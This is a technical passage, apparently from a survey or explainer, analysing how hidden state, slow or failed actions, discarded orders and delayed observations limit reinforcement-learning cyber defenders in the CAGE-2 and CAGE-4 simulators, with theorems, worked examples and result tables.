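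Pruning may limit C-POMCP's performance. Hammar and colleagues prove that identifying exactly which actions are safe to discard is as hard as solving the whole problem, so they use the base strategy to approximate which ones are. The approximation is exact if that strategy is optimal. Otherwise, pruning may discard an action that the best policy needs, and further search cannot recover it.

Hammar and colleagues also prove that C-POMCP converges to an optimal policy, but only with exact pruning and as the number of particles and the search time go to infinity. The proof doesn't bound how far the policy may be from optimal after 15 seconds of search. They report *regret*, the shortfall from the optimum, but measure it against the best known score because nobody can compute the optimum. Low regret therefore means that a defender is close to the best known one. Given BF-PPO's score, the lowest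 achievable loss against B-line is at most 12.8 points, but there is no useful lower bound on it.

Both methods also simulate the attacker's script, so they know more about their opponent than a real defender would. Hammar and colleagues list results for an attacker that is B-line or Meander with equal probability, but these figures are probably averages of the separate results and not a separate test. At every search time, C-POMCP's result over 100 steps matches the average of its results against the two attackers, to within rounding. The figures therefore probably don't show how much worse a defender does when it doesn't know which attacker it faces.

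Knowing the minimum average loss would also not show how often severe outcomes must happen. No number in a set of 100 can lie more than 9.9 standard deviations from the mean. BF-PPO's returns over 100 test episodes had standard deviations of 3.1 against B-line and 4.2 against Meander, so no episode can have ended below about −43 or −53, respectively. A five-step interruption of the operational server, which carries a 57-point penalty, therefore never happened in these tests. With 100 episodes per attacker, its true rate could still be as high as 3%.

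### A severe loss that was avoidable

Hammar and colleagues also randomly changed the layout of the user and enterprise subnets before each episode. Against B-line over 100 steps, CARDIFF's average return fell from about −14 to −429, with a standard deviation of 167, while C-POMCP still averaged −13.3. CARDIFF's result is close to the 441 points in the earlier example where the defender never notices that the attacker has taken the server.

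If C-POMCP's result is right, about 97% of CARDIFF's loss was avoidable, because the sensors, actions and attacker had not changed. CARDIFF had learned a policy that fitted one network. Someone who saw only its scores might have blamed the loss on hidden attacker activity.

The comparison somewhat favours C-POMCP, which plans with a simulator of the network and so presumably had access to the new layout. Most organisations could provide that information, but CARDIFF could not use it without retraining. C-POMCP's mean and standard deviation on the new layout also match its results on the standard layout to the last digit, as do those of the version without pruning. Hammar and colleagues may have reused the standard-layout figures because they assumed that neither method depends on the layout.

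### Why nobody can simply compute or learn the optimum

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) reviews two general obstacles, one of which is computation. Even with a complete and correct model, finding the best policy for a POMDP over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time, and most computer scientists believe such problems have no fast solution. Finding the best memoryless policy is still NP-hard. These results concern the worst case, so the problem may be easier for a particular network.

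The other obstacle is data, because in the worst case the number of episodes needed to learn a near-optimal policy grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Faster computers do not reduce that number. For example, a combination lock with ten possible actions at each of six steps has a million possible sequences. If only one sequence opens the lock and the agent observes the same thing whatever it does, it may have to try them all, and each additional step multiplies the number of sequences by ten.

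Network alerts usually carry some information, and learning becomes much easier if they carry enough. A *revealing* condition makes this precise. One version requires that for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

$$\lVert \mathbb{O}b-\mathbb{O}b'\rVert_1\ \ge\ \gamma\,\lVert b-b'\rVert_1$$

where $\mathbb{O}b$ is the distribution of the next observation under belief $b$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. Beliefs that differ must predict noticeably different observations. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the discount factor.) For the made-up host, with alerts on 60% of compromised and 5% of clean readings, $\gamma$ is 0.55. That is the total variation distance which limited detection in the previous section.

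Liu and colleagues prove that, under a closely related condition with a constant $\alpha$, an algorithm can find a near-optimal policy in a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm keeps every model that explains the data almost as well as the best one, picks the one whose best policy has the highest predicted return, runs that policy and adds the results to its data. The result limits how much data the algorithm needs, but not how much computation, because the algorithm still has to find the best policy for each model it picks.

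Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, calculate the price of weak evidence. For the hardest problems in which a single observation is revealing, any algorithm needs a number of episodes of at least the order of

$$\frac{S\sqrt{O}\,A}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}$$

where $S$, $O$ and $A$ are the numbers of states, observations and actions, and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the optimum. Halving $\alpha$ quadruples the number of episodes. If telling states apart takes several observations, each further step can multiply the requirement by the number of actions.

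CAGE-2 belongs to this harder group, because in a quiet step the defender can distinguish user access from root access only by using Analyse. With $10^{39}$ states, even a polynomial guarantee is useless in practice. BF-PPO still learned a good policy from 40,000 episodes per training run, because real networks have structure that a neural network can exploit. No theorem establishes how close to optimal such a policy is.

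### Why records of past incidents are not enough

Hammar and colleagues prove that in CAGE-2 an organisation cannot estimate the effects of defensive actions from its own logs without further assumptions, so logs alone cannot replace the simulator. The effects are not *identifiable*, which means that two models can fit everything the defender observes equally well and still predict different outcomes for the same action.

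Their proof uses a single machine on which the attacker always gets root access and the service always stays up. In one model the score is 1 if the attacker has root, and in the other it is 1 if the service is up. Rewarding the attacker's success is unrealistic, but the proof only requires the model to be possible. The defender observes the same thing in both models. If the defender cleans the machine, the score drops to 0 in the first model and remains 1 in the second.

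A more familiar version of the problem arises when analysts mostly restore machines under serious attack. Suppose 30% of restored machines are compromised again within a week, compared with 5% of untouched machines. Restoring looks harmful, although it may have prevented many further compromises. Comparing machines with similar alerts would help, but the alerts don't fully show how serious each attack was.

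Evaluating a policy therefore requires knowing how the network responds to each action or running controlled experiments. Researchers use simulators for this, so any estimate of the floor on losses is subject to the simulator's errors.

### Full sight in CAGE-4

Rice and colleagues tested the other approach by giving the two CAGE-4 reference defenders a supervisor, a hand-written rule that reads the true state of the network. When the attacker holds a machine in a defender's area, the supervisor orders that defender to restore it, then waits at least 32 steps before giving the same defender another order. It gives orders only to idle defenders, because the simulator discards orders sent to busy ones. Otherwise, the learned policy acts as usual.

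For comparison, a full-information reference defender replaces the learned policies. It sees the true state and restores every compromised machine it can, restoring each one at most once every 30 steps. It averages −275 against the impact-focused attacker.

| Defender against the impact-focused attacker | Alone | With the supervisor | Share of the distance to −275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −1,116 | −491 | 74% |
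| H-MARL Expert | −843 | −428 | 73% |

The 95% intervals for the two shares are 71 to 78% and 65 to 79%. A similar supervisor with no waiting period and a limit of 77 orders per episode raised KEEP's score to −328, closing 94% of the distance.

Against the standard attacker, the first supervisor gained only 12.5 points for KEEP and 3.3 for H-MARL Expert, and the H-MARL Expert gain is too small to distinguish from zero. The gains were small partly because of the penalty for additional Restores. Without that penalty, they would have been 37.5 points for KEEP and 28.7 for H-MARL Expert.

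### Reading the result as the value of information

In decision theory, the value of information is the difference between the best result achievable with it and the best achievable without it. In the earlier breakdown of a defender's loss, this is the gap between $L_{\text{full}}$ and $L_{\text{hidden}}$, plus the gap due to delay if the information also arrives sooner. The supervisor experiment does not isolate this value, because the new rule takes over some of the decisions as well as supplying the information. Some of the 625 points that KEEP gained may come from better decisions that the defender could have made using the ordinary alerts alone.

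Judging by the reference defender, full sight and a good policy would cut KEEP's loss from 1,116 points to at most 275. This is an upper limit because a defender with full sight could also remove malware without a full restoration or block traffic between zones. H-MARL Expert has the same sensors as KEEP and loses 843, so KEEP could have avoided about 273 points without any new information. The 568 points between 843 and 275 could come from hidden state, delay, or weaknesses that both policies share.

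Rice and colleagues ran one comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of information. They gave the same supervisory rule either the true state or a list of machines with an alert since their last clean-up. The rule raised KEEP's score by 241 points with the true state and by 35 with the list, even though many orders in both tests were lost because the defenders were busy. The list was a poor guide because only 28% of the machines on it were compromised at a given time, compared with 20% of all defended machines, and it missed just over half of the compromised ones. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, compared with 90 for the sensor in the earlier example of 10,000 machines. A particle filter could also weigh the number and age of the alerts, so it would probably narrow the gap between the two results.

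The value of information also depends on how much an unnoticed compromise would lose the defender. In the previous section, a check that revealed whether a user machine was compromised was worth 0.33 points when that loss was 5 points. If the loss were 10, the check would be worth 0.74. Above about 12 points, the defender would restore the machine without checking, so the check would only prevent unnecessary restorations. The impact-focused attacker makes each compromise much more damaging, so knowing which machines are compromised helps more.

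There is less to gain against the standard attacker, partly because much of the loss comes from the contractor network, which nobody defends. The small gains also understate the value of full sight, because the supervisor can only order restorations and much of the value of its information goes unused. With the supervisor, KEEP scored −175 and H-MARL Expert −133, both worse than the −114 that the best entry in the original challenge scored with hand-written rules and ordinary observations.

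### How often researchers leave the problem untreated

Many security agents do not use all the evidence they receive. Of the 66 papers that *SoK* surveys, 20 clearly treat a partially observable task as if the agent could see everything, and do nothing to compensate. Another 20 have milder forms of the problem. Eight of these 40 papers acknowledge the problem but do not address it. Only seven of the 66 papers are about autonomous network defence, so the rate in that field could be quite different.

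The survey recommends giving the agent several recent observations at once, using a neural network with memory, or modelling the hidden state explicitly. Any of these might prevent losses that would otherwise seem to come from poor sensors.

Designers sometimes hide information from the agent. *SoK* describes an agent that searches websites for cross-site scripting flaws. Its original observations used the same value for several kinds of attack text, so the agent could not tell which kind it had built. Giving each kind its own value raised the share of flaws found from 75% to 85% over 20 training runs. The 95% intervals overlap considerably, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

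## What happens when the defender's own actions take time or fail?

A defender that knows which machine is compromised can still fail to save it. Suppose it orders the removal of malware from a server, but the attacker still reaches its goal. The removal tool may have crashed, in which case a second attempt might have worked. The attacker may have had root access, which makes removal useless even if repeated. The removal may have finished after the attacker had moved on. Or it may never have started, because the program that carries it out was busy with another job.

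Depending on the case, the remedy is to repeat the action, choose a stronger one, start earlier, or check that the order has gone through. A defender that cannot tell the cases apart will sometimes pick the wrong remedy.

The benchmarks cover slow and failed actions unevenly. In CAGE-2, every action finishes within one step, so the defender never has to wait for one. For CAGE-4, TTCP lists no random failure chance for any defensive action, although the attacker's exploits can fail. A policy trained there gets no practice retrying actions that fail at random.

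### Actions that cannot work in the actual state

In CAGE-2, Remove is useless once the attacker has root, and the defender may not find out. In Le and Stadler's model, the defender receives the same observation after a Remove whether or not it worked. The original simulator marked every Remove as a success, according to the developer guide for the repaired version, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus* page.

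Suppose a Remove action has a 70% chance of working. If each attempt fails independently, four attempts reduce the chance of failure to 0.8%. But if Remove fails only when the attacker already has root, and there is a 30% chance of that, the chance of failure is still 30% after four attempts.

Restore avoids this problem, but it loses the defender a point and wipes the machine's decoys. In Le and Stadler's model, a restored machine goes back to the "scanned" state, so the attacker still knows about it and can exploit it again at the next step and have root one step later.

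Whether to try Remove first depends on $r$, the probability that the attacker has root. On an enterprise server, restoring at once costs 1 point. The alternative is to try Remove, check the result with Analyse, and restore only if necessary. This costs nothing if the attacker has user access. If the attacker has root, it costs 3 points: two steps of compromise and then the Restore. Trying Remove first is better when $3r<1$, or $r$ is below 33%. If the defender received a truthful report of whether the Remove had worked, it could skip Analyse, and the threshold would rise to 50%. (This ignores the lost decoys and anything the attacker does from the server in the meantime.)

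Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) measured how often two leading CAGE-2 defenders chose actions that could work, in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*. About 56% of CARDIFF's actions were Removes, but only 0.26% of its actions were Removes on a machine where the attacker had user access, so fewer than one Remove in 200 could have achieved anything. Remove carries no penalty, so CARDIFF lost only the chance to do something else in those steps. The wasted steps can't have mattered much against B-line, where CARDIFF still scores within a point of the best known result.

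In the same analysis, about 65 to 70% of Restores hit machines where a Remove would have been enough. Whether these Restores wasted a point each depends on what happens when both sides act on a machine in the same step, and sources differ on this. In Le and Stadler's model, the defender moves first, so a Remove takes effect before an escalation to root. According to the developer guide, a simultaneous escalation beats a Remove but loses to a Restore. If the guide is right, many of these Restores were sensible against an attacker that escalates straight after its exploit.

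The guide also reports that Remove fails against exploits of services running under a root or system account, and it lists the operational server's only service as running under root. Remove may therefore never work on the operational server, the most important machine in the network.

### A race between response and attack

Suppose the attacker needs $k$ more steps to reach its goal. The defender's response takes $d$ steps, works with probability $p$, and can start again at once if it fails. If a response that finishes in the attacker's last step still counts as in time, the defender can fit in $\lfloor k/d\rfloor$ attempts, the whole number of times that $d$ goes into $k$. When failures are independent,

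$$P(\text{no response lands in time})=(1-p)^{\lfloor k/d\rfloor}$$

The table compares a slow, reliable response with a quicker, less reliable one. The last column gives the chance that the slow response loses at least one race in 100 intrusions, which is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^{100}$ if it loses each race with probability $\varepsilon$.

| Steps the attacker needs | Slow response loses (5 steps, 90%) | Quick response loses (3 steps, 70%) | Slow response loses at least once in 100 |
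|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 9 | 10% | 2.7% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1% | 2.7% | 63% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0.24% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.07% | 1% |

If the attacker needs 9 steps instead of 10, the slow response no longer has time for a second attempt, and its failure rate rises tenfold. At a 1% failure rate per intrusion, the defender will more likely than not lose at least once in 100 intrusions. To keep that risk below 5%, the slow response needs time for four attempts per intrusion.

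Attackers do not all take the same time, and the fast ones account for most of the risk. Suppose the attacker reaches its goal with probability $q$ at each step. Adding up the chances that the first, second or any later attempt is the one that works in time gives

$$P(\text{no response lands in time})=1-\frac{p\,(1-q)^{d-1}}{1-(1-p)(1-q)^d}$$

With $q=0.05$ the attacker needs 20 steps on average, but the slow response fails 20.5% of the time, compared with 0.01% when the attacker always needs exactly 20. Even a perfectly reliable slow response would fail 18.5% of the time, because that is the chance that the attacker finishes within the first four steps. The quick response fails 14.9% of the time, so speed matters more than reliability here.

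Real intrusions also vary widely in speed. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average to get from their first machine to a second, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. If these times followed the same kind of distribution as in the example, a 5-minute response would come too late in 16% of intrusions and a 30-minute response in 64%, even if detection were instant.

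### Who is faster in CAGE-4?

TTCP gives each action in CAGE-4 a fixed duration:

| Steps | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | block or allow traffic | fast scan |
| 2 | Analyse, deploy a decoy | escalate to root, Impact, degrade services |
| 3 | Remove | slow scan |
| 4 | none | exploit |
| 5 | Restore | none |

If a defender orders a Restore at the moment an exploit succeeds, the Restore finishes in step 5. That is too late to stop an attacker that goes straight for its goal, because it escalates to root by the end of step 2 and completes Impact by the end of step 4. Remove would finish in step 3, but by then the attacker has root, and H-MARL Expert's developers count a Remove on such a machine as a mistake. So neither action can stop a direct attack that the defender notices only after the exploit. The defender has to act earlier, for example by placing decoys or blocking traffic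 from a compromised zone.

The standard attacker is rarely this direct. According to the settings Rice and colleagues list, an attacker with user access in a zone it hasn't fully explored escalates with probability 50%, then chooses Impact with probability 25%. If it keeps working on the same machine, it takes the direct route 12.5% of the time. For the impact-focused attacker, the probabilities are 90% and 55%, so it takes that route about half the time.

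Each defender can do only one thing at a time and cannot cancel an action once it has started. If it has just begun restoring an office computer when the attacker reaches a critical server, it has to finish that before it can start restoring the server, which may not be clean until about nine steps later. The headquarters defender has the hardest task, with up to 48 machines to cover.

### Orders that never start

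According to TTCP's documentation, agents must wait for one action to finish before starting another. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator does not enforce this rule. If a defender receives an order while it is busy, the simulator discards the order without returning an error, and the log shows only that the defender slept. The maintainers describe this behaviour as intended.

Each Restore order deducts 1 point, even when the simulator discards it. In one check, four Restores sent to a busy defender lost 4 points and did nothing. The observation that TTCP documents for learning agents has no flag showing whether the defender is busy, so an agent that relies on it would have to track how long its own actions take.

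KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their developers wrote code that reads the flag from elsewhere in the simulator. Their policies therefore send nothing while the agent is busy, but orders from a supervising human or program can still get lost.

An agent that sees the flag still needs a way to wait. When Sebastián Castro and colleagues tested language-model defenders in 2025, they left Sleep out of the available actions to keep the models active. In 101 of the 499 decisions logged in one episode, the model noted that a decoy was still being set up and ordered an Analyse anyway. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator discards such orders.

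### The gain from waiting until a defender is idle

Rice and colleagues measured the effect of lost orders by comparing the supervisor from the previous section, which waits until a defender is idle, with a version that sends each order immediately. Both versions ran on the same 100 simulated scenarios, so their episodes can be compared in pairs. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
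|---|---|---|
| **Impact-focused attacker** | | |
| Orders carried out when sent at once | 60.5% | 35.8% |
| Orders carried out after waiting | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Points gained by waiting | 172.7 (133.8 to 212.2) | 316.3 (241.5 to 393.9) |
| Part due to the Restore charge | 11.8 | 20.9 |
| **Standard attacker** | | |
| Points gained by waiting | 25.3 (15.6 to 35.2) | 27.6 (21.3 to 33.8) |
| Part due to the Restore charge | 11.9 | 20.6 |

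The charge accounts for only about 7% of each defender's gain against the impact-focused attacker. Against the standard attacker, it accounts for about half of KEEP's gain and three-quarters of H-MARL Expert's. H-MARL Expert's remaining gain of 7 points is too small to distinguish from zero, given a small gap in how the audit counted Restores.

H-MARL Expert lost more orders than KEEP partly because it was busy 53% of the time, compared with 38.5% for KEEP. But only 36% of the orders sent to H-MARL Expert went through, whereas 47% would have if they had arrived at random moments. The supervisor evidently tended to send orders when H-MARL Expert was busier than usual. A supervisor on a real network might well face the same problem, since an attack that calls for intervention also keeps the defender busy.

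Lost orders can also mislead researchers. When the supervisor sent its orders at once, a rule-based defender that used decoys scored 244 points worse than a similar one without them, which would suggest that decoys are harmful. When the supervisor waited instead, the gap shrank to 41 points. Setting up decoys had kept the defender busy, so it missed more orders. Against the standard attacker, H-MARL Expert scored 24 points worse with a supervisor that sent orders at once than with no supervisor.

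### Which of these losses have a real counterpart?

The penalty for a discarded Restore is an artefact of the simulator, because restoring a real machine interrupts its users only if the restoration happens. The missing flag is also a flaw in the benchmark that its maintainers could easily fix.

Orders get lost on real networks, for instance when a security team tries to isolate a laptop that's switched off. How much a lost order matters depends on what the sender does next. In the main experiment, the supervisor acted as if every order had gone through, so it stayed silent for its usual 32 steps after each lost order. Rice and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the lost Restores from that of the silence, but their other tests suggest the silence matters a great deal.

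In one of these tests, against the standard attacker, the supervisor could send KEEP an order at every step. Sending orders at once or waiting led to exactly the same actions in all 100 episodes, and the 327-point difference in score came entirely from the charge. The result was similar when Rice and colleagues disabled the defenders' own busy checks. H-MARL Expert carried out exactly the same actions as before and lost 146 points per episode, all from the charge. KEEP lost 100 points, also from the charge.

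An agent that keeps resending an order therefore loses almost nothing except the artificial penalty, while one that wrongly assumes its order succeeded can leave an attacker in place for a long time. A simple queue would also prevent most of the damage. Rice and colleagues tested a version that stored the first order sent while the defender was busy and delivered it once the defender was free. Against the impact-focused attacker, the queue achieved 99% of the gain from waiting for the KEEP agent and 91% for H-MARL Expert.

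The action durations in CAGE-4 are its most realistic source of delay, because reinstalling a machine takes time however good the software is. The limit of one action at a time per defender is less realistic. An automated system can isolate many machines at once, so CAGE-4 probably exaggerates the delay in isolating them, though the limit is a fair model of work that needs a technician.

### Training agents to wait

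Discarded orders can also disrupt learning, because the agent receives rewards that appear to result from an action that never happened. In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, Dudman and Bull (2025) try to prevent this with *action waiting*. The agent receives no observations while an action is in progress, so it makes no new decisions, but it still receives rewards.

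Their system, TERLA, also represents the network as a graph and chooses among five general actions, such as reinstalling the most compromised machine. A fixed rule then picks the machine to act on. TERLA trains on a modified reward based on the health of the agent's own part of the network, but all the scores below use the standard CAGE-4 reward and come from 100 test episodes.

| Defender | Action waiting | Reward in training | Mean return |
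|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | no | none | −6,650 |
| Random actions | no | none | −5,150 |
| PPO | no | standard | −2,825 |
| PPO with waiting | yes | modified | −6,300 |
| TERLA, separate agents | yes | modified | −2,773 |
| TERLA, one agent copied to every area | yes | modified | −2,048 |

PPO with waiting did little better than no defence, but the reward changed at the same time. Dudman and Bull think the modified reward was the problem, because it leaves out users' access to services and PPO had to choose among a large number of actions. They did not test waiting on its own, so neither PPO's poor result nor TERLA's better ones show whether waiting helps or harms. All these agents are far behind KEEP, at about −190.

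Rice and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect by training KEEP from scratch with and without its busy check. For each of four random seeds, both versions started from the same weights. After 100 rounds of updates, the version without the check led in all four pairs, by 454 to 1,654 points. From 200 rounds on, the version with the check led in all four. After 400 rounds, the averages were −458 with the check and −708 without it, even though both had the check switched on for this test. With only four pairs, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 500 points.

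Even this comparison changes more than whether the agent waits. With the check, the agent stops paying for discarded Restores, and steps in which it is busy drop out of its training data. KEEP's training code also credits rewards that arrive during an action to the agent's next decision. The standard method for actions that take time, the *semi-Markov* decision process, credits them to the decision that started the action. For an action that lasts $d$ steps, the agent learns from the total

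$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\gamma^i\,r_{t+i+1}+\gamma^d\,V(s_{t+d})$$

where $V(s_{t+d})$ is the estimated return from the moment the action ends. A five-step Restore would then receive the blame for the user's lost work during those five steps. In KEEP's training, whatever the defender does next receives it. Rice and colleagues leave a version that both waits and assigns rewards in the standard way to future work.

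## What does acting on out-of-date observations cost?

A defender can act too late if it learns of an attack late, even when its actions take effect instantly. On a real network, machines may send their logs in batches, and a detection system needs time to analyse them. If observations arrive two steps late, the defender chooses its action at step 10 using observations from step 8, and the attacker has acted twice since then.

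### The last observation and the actions since

*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, defines a constant observation delay of $d$ steps by

$$o_t=s_{t-d}$$

The agent receives the true state, but $d$ steps late. This definition leaves out missed and false alerts, so any loss comes from the delay alone. On a real network, the delay varies between sensors, and some signals never arrive.

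The latest observation is no longer enough to predict what happens next. If a report shows that a server was compromised at step 8, its state at step 11 also depends on whether the defender has reinstalled it in the meantime. The standard solution is to enlarge the state to include the actions since the last observation:

$$x_t=(s_{t-d},\,a_{t-d},\,a_{t-d+1},\dots,a_{t-1})$$

At each step, the enlarged state replaces its old observation with a new one, drops its oldest action and adds the newest. The next enlarged state depends only on the current one and the new action, so the process is an ordinary MDP again. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) explains that this reformulation keeps the same optimal policy and that standard algorithms work on it unchanged.

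The missing information is still missing. The enlarged state gives the agent only a belief about the present:

$$b(s_t\mid x_t)=\sum_{s_{t-d+1},\dots,s_{t-1}}\ \prod_{i=t-d}^{t-1}P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)$$

Suppose a report from two steps ago shows the hypothetical host clean, and the defender has waited since. The attacker has had two chances to get in, each with a 10% probability of success, so the host is compromised with probability $1-0.9^2=19\%$. If the defender instead reinstalled the host one step ago, only the attacker's latest chance counts, and the probability is 10%. More memory or computing power cannot improve on these estimates, because the attacker's success is random and the defender has not yet received a report of the outcome.

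In an undelayed POMDP, an optimal policy needs only the belief about the present state. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, proves that this belief can be insufficient when observations are late. The counterexample has a two-step delay and two routes to the same pair of states, with each state having probability one half. The agent learns which state it reached before choosing its second action on one route, but only afterwards on the other. A policy that receives only the 50/50 belief cannot distinguish the routes, so it cannot plan to use an observation that has yet to arrive. The enlarged state does distinguish them, because it includes the action that determined the route.

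Liotet also proves that a longer delay never raises the best achievable return, if the shorter-delay and longer-delay processes start in the same way. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (Liotet, Maran and colleagues, 2022) notes that a constant delay before actions take effect poses the same mathematical problem as a constant delay in observations. This equivalence doesn't cover CAGE-4's slow actions, because they also keep the defender busy.

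The number of enlarged states grows quickly. With the 145 actions of CAGE-2, a two-step delay multiplies the number of states by about 21,000 and a five-step delay by 64 billion. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, show that the data needed for learning does not have to grow this fast, because the agent can estimate every transition from single steps of the original process. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, their algorithm's total shortfall is, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as $K$ grows, at most of the order of

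$$D^{5/2}\sqrt{H^3SAK}$$

where $D$ is the longest delay plus one (and at most $H$), and $S$ and $A$ are the original numbers of states and actions. The average shortfall per episode therefore halves when the number of episodes quadruples. But the comparison is with the best policy that has the same delay. Training can close this shortfall without recovering any of what the delay itself costs. Finding the best policy can also take enormous computing time, since planning with a constant delay is NP-hard.

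### Gradual losses and sudden ones

In the single-host example, the cost of delay rises gradually. Suppose the defender sees the host's true state $d$ steps late and reinstalls whenever a report shows a takeover it has not yet dealt with. The attacker needs 10 steps on average to take a clean host and then keeps it for $d$ steps, so the loss per 100 steps is $100(d+1)/(d+10)$:

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
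|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per 100 steps | 10 | 18 | 25 | 31 | 36 | 40 |

When reports arrive five steps late, this defender loses more than one that ignores all reports and reinstalls every fifth step, which loses 38. The floor on losses here therefore cannot exceed 38, however late the reports are.

In other tasks, one more step of delay can sharply reduce the reward. Chen and colleagues construct a process with two states and two actions in which an agent loses no reward with a delay of $d$ steps but loses half the achievable reward with a delay of $d+1$ steps. For example, when $d=3$, the state is chosen at random at step 1 and stays the same through step 4. Only the action at step 4 matters, and it earns 1 point if it matches the state. With a delay of three steps, the agent learns the initial state at step 4 and can always earn the point. With a delay of four steps, it learns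 the state at step 5, after it has acted, so every policy is guessing and earns half a point on average.

Luck can soften this only slightly over many episodes. With probability at least $1-\gamma$ (here $\gamma$ is an error probability, not the discount factor), the average loss over $K$ episodes is at least

$$\frac12-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2K}\ln\frac1\gamma}$$

For 1,000 episodes and $\gamma=0.05$, that is 0.46 points per episode.

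A slightly longer delay can do harm even when a short one does not, for example when a defender has to isolate one of two servers before an attack reaches its goal. CAGE-2 contains a milder case, in which an alert that arrives one step late can force the defender to use Restore instead of Remove. A test in which a short delay does no harm is therefore weak evidence that a slightly longer one is harmless.

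Chen and colleagues also limit the loss from above. The main term, added up over the steps of an episode, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\Big[\max_a r(s,a)\Big]-\max_a\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\big[r(s,a)\big]$$

This is the difference between choosing an action after learning the state and choosing one from the belief alone. In the two-state example, it is 1 − ½ at the decisive step. A second term accounts for the different states that the delayed and undelayed policies reach. Both terms are zero if nothing in the process is random, because the agent can then work out the present state from the last observation and its own actions since. A defender could therefore track a completely predictable attacker from old reports, but delay hurts when the attacker's choices and the success of its exploits are uncertain.

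The numerical experiment is less convincing. In a process with 20 states, the reported loss rises with the delay, reaching 0.21 points per 10-step episode when transitions are nearly deterministic and 0.33 when they are more random. However, one action is best in every state of this process, so an agent that always chose it would need no observations. The reported losses must therefore come from something in the setup other than out-of-date observations.

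### When a stale action cannot be undone

*Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models* (Karamzade, Kalsi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a one-step delay eventually makes every policy fail. In state $s_1$, the right action is $a_1$, which earns 1 point. In $s_2$, it is $a_2$, which earns nothing. After a right action, the next state is $s_2$ with probability $\delta$, which is at most one half, and $s_1$ otherwise. A wrong action leads to $s_3$, which has no rewards and no exit.

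Without a delay, the agent sees which state it is in and never makes a mistake. With a one-step delay, it can do no better than bet on $s_1$, the more likely state, and at each step it loses that bet with probability $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 2%, its chance of surviving 100 such steps is

$$0.98^{100}\approx 13\%$$

With discount factor $\gamma$, the best returns for an agent that starts in $s_1$ are

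$$V_{\text{prompt}}=\frac{1-\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma},\qquad V_{\text{late}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta}$$

without and with the delay. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.02$, the best return falls from 98 to 34. With $\delta=0.5$ it falls from about 50 to 2.

Adding a third action, waiting, that is safe in both states but earns nothing would not solve the problem. If the next state were drawn in the same way after waiting, the agent would be just as uncertain at the next step, so delaying a risky action would not make it safer. The agent could survive indefinitely only by always waiting and earning nothing, like a defender that keeps its network disconnected.

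An irreversible mistake affects every later step. The table compares mistakes that lose 1 point once with mistakes that lose 1 point in the step where they occur and in every remaining step of a 100-step episode.

| Chance of a mistake per step | A mistake affects | Average loss | Average loss in the worst 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | one step | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 2% | all remaining steps | 57.5 | 100 |
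| 0.02% | one step | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.02% | all remaining steps | 1.0 | 75 |

In the last row, 98% of episodes have no loss and the average loss is only 1 point. Almost all the risk comes from the few episodes where a mistake happens early.

CAGE-2 is more forgiving than this, because Restore can recover a machine at any time. Real attacks can do permanent damage. Stolen data can't be taken back, and some attackers also try to prevent recovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by the security company Mandiant, describes ransomware groups that delete cloud backups and attack the systems an organisation would use to recover.

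### Loss in proportion to uncertainty

In some tasks a slightly wrong action is only slightly worse than the right one, as when a robot moves its arm a little too far. For tasks of this kind, Liotet and colleagues prove that, for any chosen smoothness constants, there is a process in which every delayed policy $\tilde\pi$ falls short by at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid x)}\big[V^*(s)\big]-V^{\tilde\pi}(x)\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{L_QL_\pi}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim d_x^{\tilde\pi}}\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid x')}(s)}\Big]$$

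The symbols mean:

- $x$ is the enlarged state at the start, and $b(\cdot\mid x)$ is the belief about the present state that follows from it.
- $V^*(s)$ is the return of the best undelayed policy from state $s$, and $V^{\tilde\pi}(x)$ is the return of the delayed policy.
- $L_\pi$ limits how quickly the best action changes as the state changes.
- $L_Q$ limits how quickly the return changes as the action changes.
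- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps that count.
- $d_x^{\tilde\pi}$ is the distribution of enlarged states $x'$ that the delayed policy visits, with later visits discounted.
- The square root of the variance is the standard deviation of the present state under the belief.
- The $\pi$ in $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ is the number 3.14, so this factor is about 0.80.

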